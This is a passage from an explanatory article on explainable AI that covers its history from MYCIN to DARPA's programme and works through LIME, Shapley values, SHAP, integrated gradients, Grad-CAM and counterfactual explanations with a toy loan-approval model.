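# Explainable AI: its goals, its methods and whether its explanations can support high-stakes review

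## How explainable AI arose and what it set out to do

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make the outputs of opaque machine-learning models understandable to people. Given a model that predicts, for instance, whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, its methods produce an account of the prediction, such as a score for each input, a similar past case, or a short set of rules that roughly matches the model. The field took its present shape around 2016, but by the early 1980s researchers in medical computing had already run into its hardest problem, which is that an account of how a program reached its answer may not show whether the answer is right or what facts about the world make it right. Judges, regulators, doctors and scientists who review a decision often want to know both.

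### Why a trained model is a black box

In ordinary software, a person writes the instructions. A bank's programmer might write a line that rejects every applicant whose debt payments exceed half their income, and anyone who wants to know why the program rejected an applicant can find that line.

Machine learning replaces the line with a fitting procedure. The bank gathers records of past loans. Each record holds features, which are items of input such as the applicant's income and debts, and a target, the real-world quantity that the bank wants to predict, here whether the borrower repaid. An engineer then chooses a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The simplest useful one is a weighted sum:

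score = (w₁ × income) + (w₂ × debts)

A high score means the borrower is likely to repay. The weights start at arbitrary values. The training procedure applies the formula to past records, compares each score with what the borrower did, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors stop falling. People can read the resulting formula. If w₂ ends up at −2, for example, each extra unit of debt lowers the score by two points for every applicant.

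A neural network chains many of these sums together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as layers of small processing units, with weights that set the strength of the connections between them. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Nobody specifies these features; the network learns them through the same error-shrinking procedure. The network also transforms the sums nonlinearly between layers. For example, a unit may pass on nothing until its total rises above zero. As a result, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so debt may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another. A large network has billions of weights, and a single weight means very little by itself.

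A black-box model, as the term is used here, is one whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose path from one to the other they cannot follow. This is a different problem from secrecy. If a lender hides a two-weight formula as a trade secret, disclosure solves the problem, but the makers of a large network can print out every weight and leave readers little better able to follow it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says this of his own firm's products. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he borrows a colleague's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built", meaning that engineers set the conditions for growth but find the resulting structure hard to predict or explain. This was still true in September 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that every leading AI laboratory had a team assigned to work out what its own models were doing.

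How opaque a model is also depends on who is trying to understand it. A statistician may understand a formula that means nothing to a loan applicant. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a long critique of the field, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of opaque model: those whose calculations even their developers can't follow, those whose scientific basis is unknown to specialists in the subject, and those that merely make no common sense to a lay user.

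### Programs that printed their own rules

The first programs that explained themselves could do so because people had written their knowledge in by hand. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, used if–then rules supplied by medical experts. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the project's own history, traces its explanations back to a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. At the weekly meetings, the group saw that an English version would tell a physician why the program was asking its current question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, which a user could type repeatedly to trace the reasoning up towards the program's ultimate goal, and added HOW to trace it down through the branches.

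In a sample session from the work of William Clancey, another member of the group, the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences, and the physician types WHY. The program prints a rule that connects the answer to whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up a rule that connects immunosuppression to whether the patient has received corticosteroids. A third shows that the program is ultimately trying to identify the organism behind a case of bacterial meningitis, and that steroid treatment is evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

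The team expected explanations to persuade doctors to accept its program. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, begins from the premise that experts and non-experts will more readily accept a program that can explain its actions. When the group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations came out as the most important requirement for an acceptable consulting program.

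Clancey ran into trouble when he tried to teach medical students with the same rules. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule that bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. The program could report that it had applied the rule, but not that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, because nobody had entered that. It also could not explain why it took up one hypothesis before another, because the experts had left their strategy implicit in the order of a rule's clauses, and the order of the rules themselves was often just the order in which someone had typed them in. When the researchers asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not.

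MYCIN's traces were about as accurate as an explanation of a program can be, because they reported the very rules that had produced the advice. Students who read them still did not learn why those rules were good. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) gave up part of the original ambition. In the 1970s, the group had considered a rule's written rationale objective documentation of why the rule was correct. Clancey came to see it as a design note written after the fact, which helps whoever has to revise the rule but does not prove it right.

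### DARPA's programme and the spread of post-hoc methods

Rule-based systems then lost ground to machine learning, and their traces became less common too. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals published on 10 August by the US Defense Department's research agency, describes the old systems as expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Their successors performed better but provided less explanation, so the problem of explainability was "to some extent, the result of AI's success".

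The programme aimed to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because it makes too much trust as much a failure as too little. DARPA had in mind a user such as an intelligence analyst who receives a computer's recommendation and must decide whether to pursue it. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), which followed in the same month, specified a user who is an expert in the subject but knows little about machine learning.

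DARPA outlined three strategies. Under "deep explanation", researchers would redesign neural networks so that their internal workings were easier to describe. Under "interpretable models", they would train something more structured, such as a short list of rules. Under "model induction", they would leave the original model unchanged and use a separate program to feed it inputs, observe the outputs and infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. DARPA's example of model induction was LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had just published. The announcement also asserted an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep networks the most accurate and decision trees the most readable. This claim greatly influenced the field's direction, because anyone who believes it will keep the accurate model and look for a way to explain it.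 DARPA offered little evidence for the claim. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha call the well-known graph of the trade-off "notional". It shows an expected relationship and is not based on measurements.

Work began in May 2017 with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha, who were involved in the programme, insisted that an explanation's quality had to be judged by what people did with it, not by examining the model alone. The evaluation plan therefore compared people who used a system with full, partial or no explanations, alongside a control group who used a conventional system. The researchers planned to measure users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system as much as it deserved. By 2021 the studies had involved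 some 12,700 participants. Turek's DARPA presentation that year, *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. It also reported that the effort of reading explanations could hinder users.

Also in 2016, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. Afroogh and colleagues say it created a "right to explanation" of automated decisions, a reading that lawyers dispute, and made explanation a compliance matter for companies. They also say the DARPA programme brought post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure explains a model after training, into the mainstream, while models that people could read directly became secondary. DARPA's call for proposals already cited LIME as promising recent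 work, so the programme gave momentum to research that others had started, although Afroogh and colleagues write as if DARPA's money had produced LIME. Methods that need only inputs and outputs are attractive because they work on almost any model, including one already in service.

Methods multiplied after that, as did surveys of them. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, lists more than a dozen surveys with over 1,000 citations each and notes that a survey of the surveys has since appeared.

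### Who wants an explanation, and for what

The MYCIN group had listed five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Turek's presentation instead groups the reasons by audience: developers, end users, and policymakers and regulators.

Developers want explanations that help them find faults. One tool from the DARPA programme helped people spot classifiers that someone had secretly altered to give a wrong answer when an image contained a hidden trigger. An explanation is useful for this purpose if it leads an engineer to the fault, even if it is long, ugly and incomplete. Users such as analysts and radiologists want calibrated trust, which means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Regulators want to know whether a pattern of decisions complies with the rules, and a model's opacity can prevent its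 use. Amodei gives mortgage assessment as a case where the law requires explainable decisions. Scientists may care little about the model itself. Amodei notes that AI has improved predictions about DNA and protein sequences without giving biologists insight into the patterns behind them, and biologists want to understand the mechanism in the cell.

Turek's chart omits the person affected by the decision. When someone applies for a loan, the bank's loan officer is the one who uses the model. The applicant wants an explanation that gives her grounds to contest a refusal or offers recourse, meaning a change she can actually make to get a different decision.

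These aims conflict. Persuasion was a respectable goal for MYCIN's builders, who reasoned that physicians carry the legal responsibility and so must be convinced before they act. But an explanation that persuades a physician to follow bad advice meets that goal at the expense of calibrated trust. Institutions and the people they judge also have different interests. In Turek's chart, explanations are meant to "justify actions taken and decisions made", whereas a refused applicant needs one that would expose any mistake. The institution usually picks the method. Accuracy also conflicts with readability. Afroogh and colleagues argue that an explanation detailed enough to be true of a large model will overwhelm most readers, while one simple enough to read will misdescribe the model. They call this a paradox, but it looks more like a trade-off that is more severe for some models and readers than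 for others. Even so, a single explanation is unlikely to serve the engineer and the applicant equally well.

### Terms

Because "explainable AI" covers so many purposes, its vocabulary never settled. Some researchers treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, others distinguish between them, and Afroogh and colleagues have found terms that combine the two, such as "interpretable explanations". Gunning and Aha say that DARPA chose "explainable" to signal its interest in the psychology of explanation. AI laboratories tend to use "interpretability" for the study of how a network works internally. Karimi concludes that there is no consensus about how to achieve explainability.

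Four terms have meanings stable enough to use here. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, as with the two-weight sum above. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as one applicant's refusal. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its inputs. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, regardless of whether the model is any good.

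Afroogh and colleagues argue from this last idea that any explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful. A completely faithful post-hoc explanation, they reason, would amount to the model itself in readable form, so the model would no longer be a black box. This argument has force for global explanations but is less convincing for local ones, because a statement can be partial and still true. For example, "With lower debts and nothing else changed, the model would have approved this applicant" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but anyone with access to the model can check it by running it once more.

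### The loan model, and three questions in one word

A small model with two features illustrates the remaining distinctions. It approves an applicant only if their income is steady and their debts are low. Ana and Ben both have high debts, but only Ana has a steady income.

| Income | Debts | Output | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | low | approve | |
| steady | high | refuse | Ana |
| unsteady | low | refuse | |
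| unsteady | high | refuse | Ben |

The model rejects both. The outputs would be the same whether a bank wrote this rule down or a large network learned it in training without anyone at the bank knowing.

Karimi, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes three kinds of query that one can put to such a system or to the world around it. The first concerns association, what goes along with what: among past borrowers, did those with high debts repay less often? Records can answer that. An intervention sets something to a chosen value from outside, and the query is what happens then. If a charity paid off the debts of a thousand borrowers picked at random, would more of them repay their loans? The records may mislead here, because people with high debts may differ from the rest in other ways, through poor health, say. A counterfactual query goes back to one case that has already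 happened and asks how it would have turned out had something been different. Ana was refused; would she have been approved with low debts? (Formal causal models give all three kinds an exact meaning.)

Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to test on the model. If we change Ana's debts to "low" and run the model again, it approves her. Ben needs both low debts and a steady income to be approved. We can't run the same kind of test to learn what would have happened in Ana's life if her debts had been low.

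When Ana asks why the bank refused her, she may be asking any of three questions. The first is what the model computed. The table shows this completely. Her income passed, her debts failed, and failing either test is enough for a refusal. The second is whether the refusal was right, which the table doesn't show. The bank may have entered someone else's debts under her name, lending law may forbid the rule, or the bank's own policy may require an officer to consider a guarantor, for whom the model has no feature. Checking any of these takes documents and rules from outside the model. The result is either a justification, meaning reasons that show the decision was right under the applicable rules, or the discovery that there is none. The third question is whether high debts actually cause people like her to default.

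Karimi instead sorts the field's questions by whether they concern the data, the model or a decision. This scheme covers how a model calculated its output and what causes what in the world, but it has no obvious place for whether a decision was right, which a court would ask first. All three questions were already distinct in the case of MYCIN's tetracycline rule. The program's trace showed the calculation, the chemistry of growing bones explained the harm behind the rule, and whether to withhold the drug from a particular child with a dangerous infection remained a matter of medical judgement.

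The answers can differ in a single case. Suppose Ana clears her debts with a private loan from her brother, which appears in no record. The bank's file now lists her debts as low, so the model approves her, as a faithful explanation would have predicted. But she still owes as much as before, and her ability to repay has not changed.

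## Methods that score each input's contribution

The table behind Ana's refusal has four rows, so anyone can read it. A real lender's model may use hundreds of features, and its table would have too many rows to print. Feature attribution offers a summary instead, giving each feature a score for its contribution to one output.

In the two-weight sum, each unit of debt contributes −2 points, so an applicant with four units loses eight points. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that such a product is an implicit comparison. The applicant loses eight points relative to someone with no debt, but only two relative to someone with three units. Every method below compares the case with something, whether or not it states the comparison. In most real models, features also act jointly, so a method needs a rule for dividing up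 an effect that no single feature produced.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a small weighted sum to the black-box model in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too intricate to summarise as a whole may still behave simply close to a single input. Their procedure has five steps:

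1. Divide the case into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text, the columns of a table, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Create variants of the case by switching off random pieces. A word disappears, a patch turns grey, or a value in a table gives way to another value.
3. Run the black-box model on every variant and record its output.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²). Here D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
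5. Fit a weighted sum with at most K terms to the recorded outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted variants count most.

The coefficients of the fitted sum are the explanation. Each one estimates how much the model's output differs, across the weighted variants, between when a piece is present and when it is absent. For tables of numbers, the default software first cuts each feature into ranges, so the coefficient belongs to a statement such as "debts between 15,000 and 20,000" and not to debts in general (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, 2020).

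The user chooses the pieces, what replaces a missing piece, the number of variants, σ and K. The loan model shows how much one of these choices can matter. Suppose LIME samples the four combinations of income and debts equally often, and D² is the number of features on which a variant differs from the applicant. The fitted coefficients, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, are then:

| Kernel width σ | Ana: steady income | Ana: high debts | Ben: unsteady income | Ben: high debts |
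|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.73 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | +0.02 | −0.98 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

A narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to the original case and to variants that differ from it in one feature. Lower debts alone would get Ana approved, so her debts receive nearly all of the score. No single change would get Ben approved, so both his scores are close to zero, even though he fails both of the bank's tests.

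There is no settled rule for choosing the width σ. *Green LIME* (2025) calls it difficult, if not impossible, to set a reasonable width when the shape of the model's decision surface is unclear, which is the usual reason for using LIME. A mathematical analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that the coefficients follow the model's slopes to some extent, but that the width affects their size in complicated ways. It advises readers not to take the exact values too seriously. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) notes that the usual sampling scheme ignores dependencies between features, and that two runs on the same case can give different explanations because the variants are random.

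People still use LIME despite these problems. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the many attempts to repair it, reports that more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025. The repairs can conflict with each other. For example, drawing more variants makes the result more stable but takes longer.

Most of LIME's computing time is spent running the model on the variants. In 2016, 5,000 variants took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, while explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged cases where the method fails regardless of how much computation it uses. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of present and absent patches can express that. If the model is highly nonlinear even for inputs close to the case being explained,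 no weighted sum will fit well, although the user can measure how bad the fit is.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, presents it as a way to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, whether to trust a model, and which of two models to deploy. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations featured words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. An engineer who sees "Posting" at the top of the list knows that something is wrong whether its coefficient is 0.2 or 0.4, so the instability of LIME's coefficients matters little for this purpose. It matters much more to someone who wants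 to know whether income or debts weighed more heavily in a loan refusal.

### Shapley values

LIME's division of credit depends on a kernel that someone has to pick, whereas Shapley values come from an attempt to derive the division from principles. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the change in profit when they arrive, averaged over every possible order in which the employees could arrive one at a time. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing such values, credits Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko with first applying the idea to a model's predictions, in 2010. The features replace the employees, and the model's output replaces the profit.

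The formula is:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i.
- N is the set of all features, and n is their number.
- S is a group of features that leaves out i. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the value of the group: here, the model's average output when the features in S keep the values they have in the case and the rest take values from the baseline.
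- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change when feature i joins the group.
- |S| is the number of features in S, and "!" means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the loan model, let the baseline be the four combinations of income and debts, all equally likely. The model approves one of the four, so its average output is 0.25. Ana has a steady income and high debts, which gives four group values:

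- v(no features) = 0.25.
- v(income) = 0.5, because with a steady income the model approves when debts are low, which is half the time.
- v(debts) = 0, because high debts rule out approval.
- v(income and debts) = 0, the model's actual output for Ana.

There are two orders in which to add the features, and each counts for half:

| Order | Income's contribution | Debts' contribution |
|---|---|---|
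| Income first | 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Debts first | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Average | **+0.125** | **−0.375** |

The two scores sum to −0.25, which is the gap between Ana's output of 0 and the average of 0.25.

Ben has an unsteady income and high debts, and either one rules out approval. So v(income), v(debts) and v(income and debts) are all 0. The feature added first lowers the output from 0.25 to 0 and gets −0.25, and the second changes nothing and gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each feature scores −0.125, and again the scores sum to −0.25.

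Ana's −0.375 is therefore the average drop in expected output when her high debts enter the calculation. Low debts would raise her output by 1, not by 0.375, and would not change Ben's output, even though his debts score is −0.125. The scores are easy to mistake for forecasts of what changing an input would do, but they are not, which makes them a problem for any legal test that asks whether the refusal would have happened without a given factor.

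### SHAP, and the rules that the scores obey

With two features there are four groups to evaluate. Each extra feature doubles the number, so thirty features make more than a billion groups. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which defines Shapley values for a model's prediction and includes several methods for approximating them.

Their best-known general method, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a different weighting. If M is the number of pieces and s the number switched on, a variant's weight is:

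(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s pieces out of M. The weight becomes infinite when all the pieces are on or all are off, which forces the fitted sum to match both the model's output for the case and its average output over the baseline. Ordinary LIME has no such constraint. In the loan example with σ = 10, LIME's fitted sum is about 0.25 for Ana, whose actual output is 0. With the new weights and enough variants, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In practice the software samples some of the variants, so its results still vary from run to run, but they vary around the Shapley values, which are exactly defined. LIME's coefficients have no exact definition until someone chooses σ.

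The difficulty of the exact calculation depends on the model. For models built from decision trees, Chen and colleagues describe fast algorithms that don't use random sampling. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that computing the exact values is "#P-hard", a level of difficulty that computer scientists consider even worse than NP-hard, and responds with provable bounds on the values.

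Lundberg and Lee justified the choice of Shapley values by the rules that they obey. The most important is completeness, which they call local accuracy and game theorists call efficiency. It requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output and the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − (average output over the baseline)

Another rule is linearity. If a bank averages the outputs of two models, each feature's score for the combined model must be the average of its scores for the two. Suppose the second model approves everyone with low debts. Ana's scores for income and debts are +0.125 and −0.375 in the first model and 0 and −0.5 in the second, so her scores in the combined model are +0.0625 and −0.4375. These sum to −0.375, which is the combined model's output for Ana (0) minus its average output (0.375). Linearity is convenient for models made of many trees, since software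 can score each tree separately and average the results.

Completeness is a useful check on the total, but it doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. In the table of Ana's two orders, +0.25 and −0.5 add up to −0.25, and so do 0 and −0.25. Symmetry, the requirement that features with identical roles get identical scores, rules out using a single order. Lundberg and Lee believed that their other conditions made this requirement redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample, a method that always adds the features in one fixed order but still meets the other conditions. When symmetry is also required, the Shapley value is the only solution for a given v.

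SHAP's stated aims were broader than LIME's. Lundberg and Lee wanted explanations to give users appropriate trust and show how a model could be improved, but also to support understanding of "the process being modeled", which lies outside the model. Their experiments with people tested only whether SHAP divides credit the way people do. In one, they described a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, then asked 30 people to divide the credit for a score of 2. In another, 52 people divided a prize among three men. The answers matched SHAP much better than its rivals. This is good evidence that Shapley values match common ideas of fair credit, but it doesn't show whether the scores help anyone judge a model, let alone the process behind the data.

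### What the case is compared with

The uniqueness result for Shapley values takes the value v(S) of each group of inputs S as given, but v(S) depends on the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this choice makes the result meaningless in practice, because researchers compute very different quantities and call them all Shapley values.

The simplest baseline is a single reference case. Compared with one approved applicant, who has a steady income and low debts, Ana scores 0 for income and −1 for debts. These scores clearly show what separates her from that applicant, but the choice of baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with gender among its features and an all-zeros baseline. For a man, being male scores 0 if the programmer codes male as 0 but −10 if the programmer codes male as 1, even though the two versions of the model give identical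 outputs.

For loans, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline that matches the applicant on everything she can't change, such as her age. Those features then score zero, and the features she can change account for the whole difference between her result and the baseline's. This might help an applicant looking for recourse, but it wouldn't help someone investigating age discrimination, because age would score zero however the model used it.

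The usual alternative is to average over many cases, often the training records. Researchers disagree about what values should then replace a feature that is left out of the group.

- *Marginal* values come from the whole population, regardless of the features that remain: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].
- *Conditional* values come only from people who share the remaining features: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ].

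E means the average, x_S the case's values for the features in S, and X_rest the values drawn for the others. The two versions agree when features are independent, as in the four equally likely combinations above. Suppose instead that steady incomes and low debts tend to go together: 40% of applicants have both, 40% have neither, and each mixed combination accounts for 10%. The average output is now 0.4. If we fix only Ana's steady income, the marginal version pairs it with low debts half the time, because half of all applicants have low debts. The conditional version pairs it with low debts 80% of the time, because 80% of people with steady incomes have them. The scores come out as follows:

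| Comparison | Ana: income | Ana: debts | Ben: income | Ben: debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four combinations equally likely | +0.125 | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| One approved applicant | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correlated population, marginal | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Correlated population, conditional | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The model never changes. Ana's income score nevertheless ranges from nothing to +0.2, and every row passes the completeness check.

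Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but, because these are hard to estimate, suggested marginal ones as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place. Their example is a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, both features are 0 or 1 and always equal. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the conditional version gives the ignored feature a score of 0.25, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. The marginal version gives it 0. They reason that to find out what an input does, one should intervene on it and leave the others as they were, which is what the marginal average describes. They specify that this intervention changes only the number fed into the model, not the applicant's actual circumstances.

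One argument for conditional averages is that marginal averages can test the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a person of average height who weighs 30 kilograms. *shapr* argues that the model saw nothing like this in training, so its output there has little practical relevance. Conditional scores can also expose proxies. If a lender's model leaves out a protected characteristic but uses features that track it closely, the characteristic can still get a high score. A high score therefore does not prove that the model uses the feature. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not include body mass index. Conditional scores still ranked the index as important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did include.

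Chen and colleagues recommend marginal scores for showing how the model uses its inputs and conditional scores for showing what information its output carries. That seems right, but it means that a report giving "the SHAP value" of income is incomplete unless it states which version it used and which population supplied the comparison. The marginal version is the better fit for Ana's first question, what the model computed. It can also be easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) identifies settings in which the conditional version is NP-hard while the marginal version takes a manageable number of steps, although for neural networks the problem remains hard even with a single reference case.

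### Gradients and integrated gradients

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs. With access to a neural network's internals, one can instead compute gradients using the same procedure that trains the network, which takes less computation. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases slightly and the rest stay fixed. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for every feature, even for an image with tens of thousands of pixels. Engineers had long debugged linear models by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value, and gradients let them do something similar with a network.

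A gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a model with a single input. Its output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although only the input could have raised the output. The same can happen when a network gives an answer with very high confidence.

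Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects slopes along the way from a baseline to the case:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, x is the case and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the total change in the feature. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives a score of 1, the full rise in the output.

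The result is feature i's share of the change in output along that particular path, and the shares satisfy both completeness and linearity. The calculation needs the gradient at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. Completeness means the shares should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, the calculation needs more points. Because the method needs gradients, it doesn't work on models built from decision trees or on the four-row loan table.

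Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same output differently. One example is a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. It resembles the loan rule because a strong value on one side can't make up for a weak one on the other. If the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3), integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to the first number, which limits the result, while Shapley values give each number 0.5. The inventors of integrated gradients call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective", but they argued that theirs was the only one of its kind to satisfy a certain set of rules. Other researchers found counterexamples to that claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since provided four corrected versions of it.

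The baseline matters here as well. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a solid black baseline to represent the absence of signal. But the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero. On a chest X-ray, the air that escapes around a collapsed lung looks dark, so with a black baseline the method would give little credit to the region a radiologist would point to.

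Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the method for debugging networks, extracting rules from them, and helping users such as eye specialists understand the grade a network assigns. Using it, they found that a network for classifying questions treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. They justified the method with axioms because they could not find an experiment that would show whether an absurd explanation was the fault of the explanation method or the model. They also acknowledged that the scores don't show how features interact or what logic the network follows.

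### Grad-CAM heatmaps

Scores for single pixels tend to produce a scatter of dots that is hard to read. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) scores regions instead. It works on convolutional networks, a common design for images in which each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each map shows where in the image a learned pattern appears, such as fur or a wheel. The maps in the last convolutional layer show fairly complex patterns and still keep their rough positions.

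The method first works out how much each map matters to a chosen class c, such as "cat":

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of map k in row i and column j, yᶜ is the network's raw score for the class, and Z is the number of cells in the map. So αₖ is the average slope of the class score with respect to that map. Grad-CAM then adds the maps together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

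heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Software stretches the grid over the original picture and colours it, usually with red for high values. The whole process takes one run forward and part of a run backward, which makes it much faster than rerunning the network for each part of the image that is covered up.

Red marks areas where the patterns that raise the class score, judged by their average slopes, are strongly present. This is a looser measure of contribution than a Shapley value or an integrated gradient, because the heatmap has no baseline, its values don't add up to the output, and setting negative totals to zero removes evidence against the class. The heatmap is also coarse. Its grid has 14 by 14 cells for the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so a single cell can cover a small fracture or lesion and a good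 deal of healthy tissue.

Selvaraju and colleagues had different uses in mind for heatmaps at different stages of AI. For systems weaker than people, heatmaps should help researchers find out why the systems fail. For systems about as good as people, they should give users appropriate trust, and for stronger systems they should help the machine teach people. The first use is the least demanding, since an engineer can follow up a suspicious red patch with further tests. A heatmap centred on a cat tells a user less than it appears to, because it shows where the network detected something but not what it detected. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmap easily locates the cat but does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over other kinds. To address this, they multiplied the heatmap by a finer pixel-level map, which brought out the stripes, the pointed ears and the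 eyes.

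## Explanations by changed inputs, examples and concepts

Ana's high debts have a Shapley value of −0.375 in the loan model, but she can't tell from that number that low debts alone would have got her approved. A counterfactual explanation gives her this information by naming a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have offered a loan to someone earning £45,000.

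They wanted explanations to serve the refused applicant rather than the engineer. An explanation should help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, or show her what to change before she applies again. They argued that none of these requires her to follow the model's internal logic, so a lender can explain the decision of a network of any size without publishing the network.

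### The search for the nearest different outcome

Training holds the records fixed and adjusts the weights. A counterfactual search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the record. Starting from the applicant's features x and a desired output y′, it looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises a record whose output f(x′) misses the desired one, and d penalises distance from the applicant's real record. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

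d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

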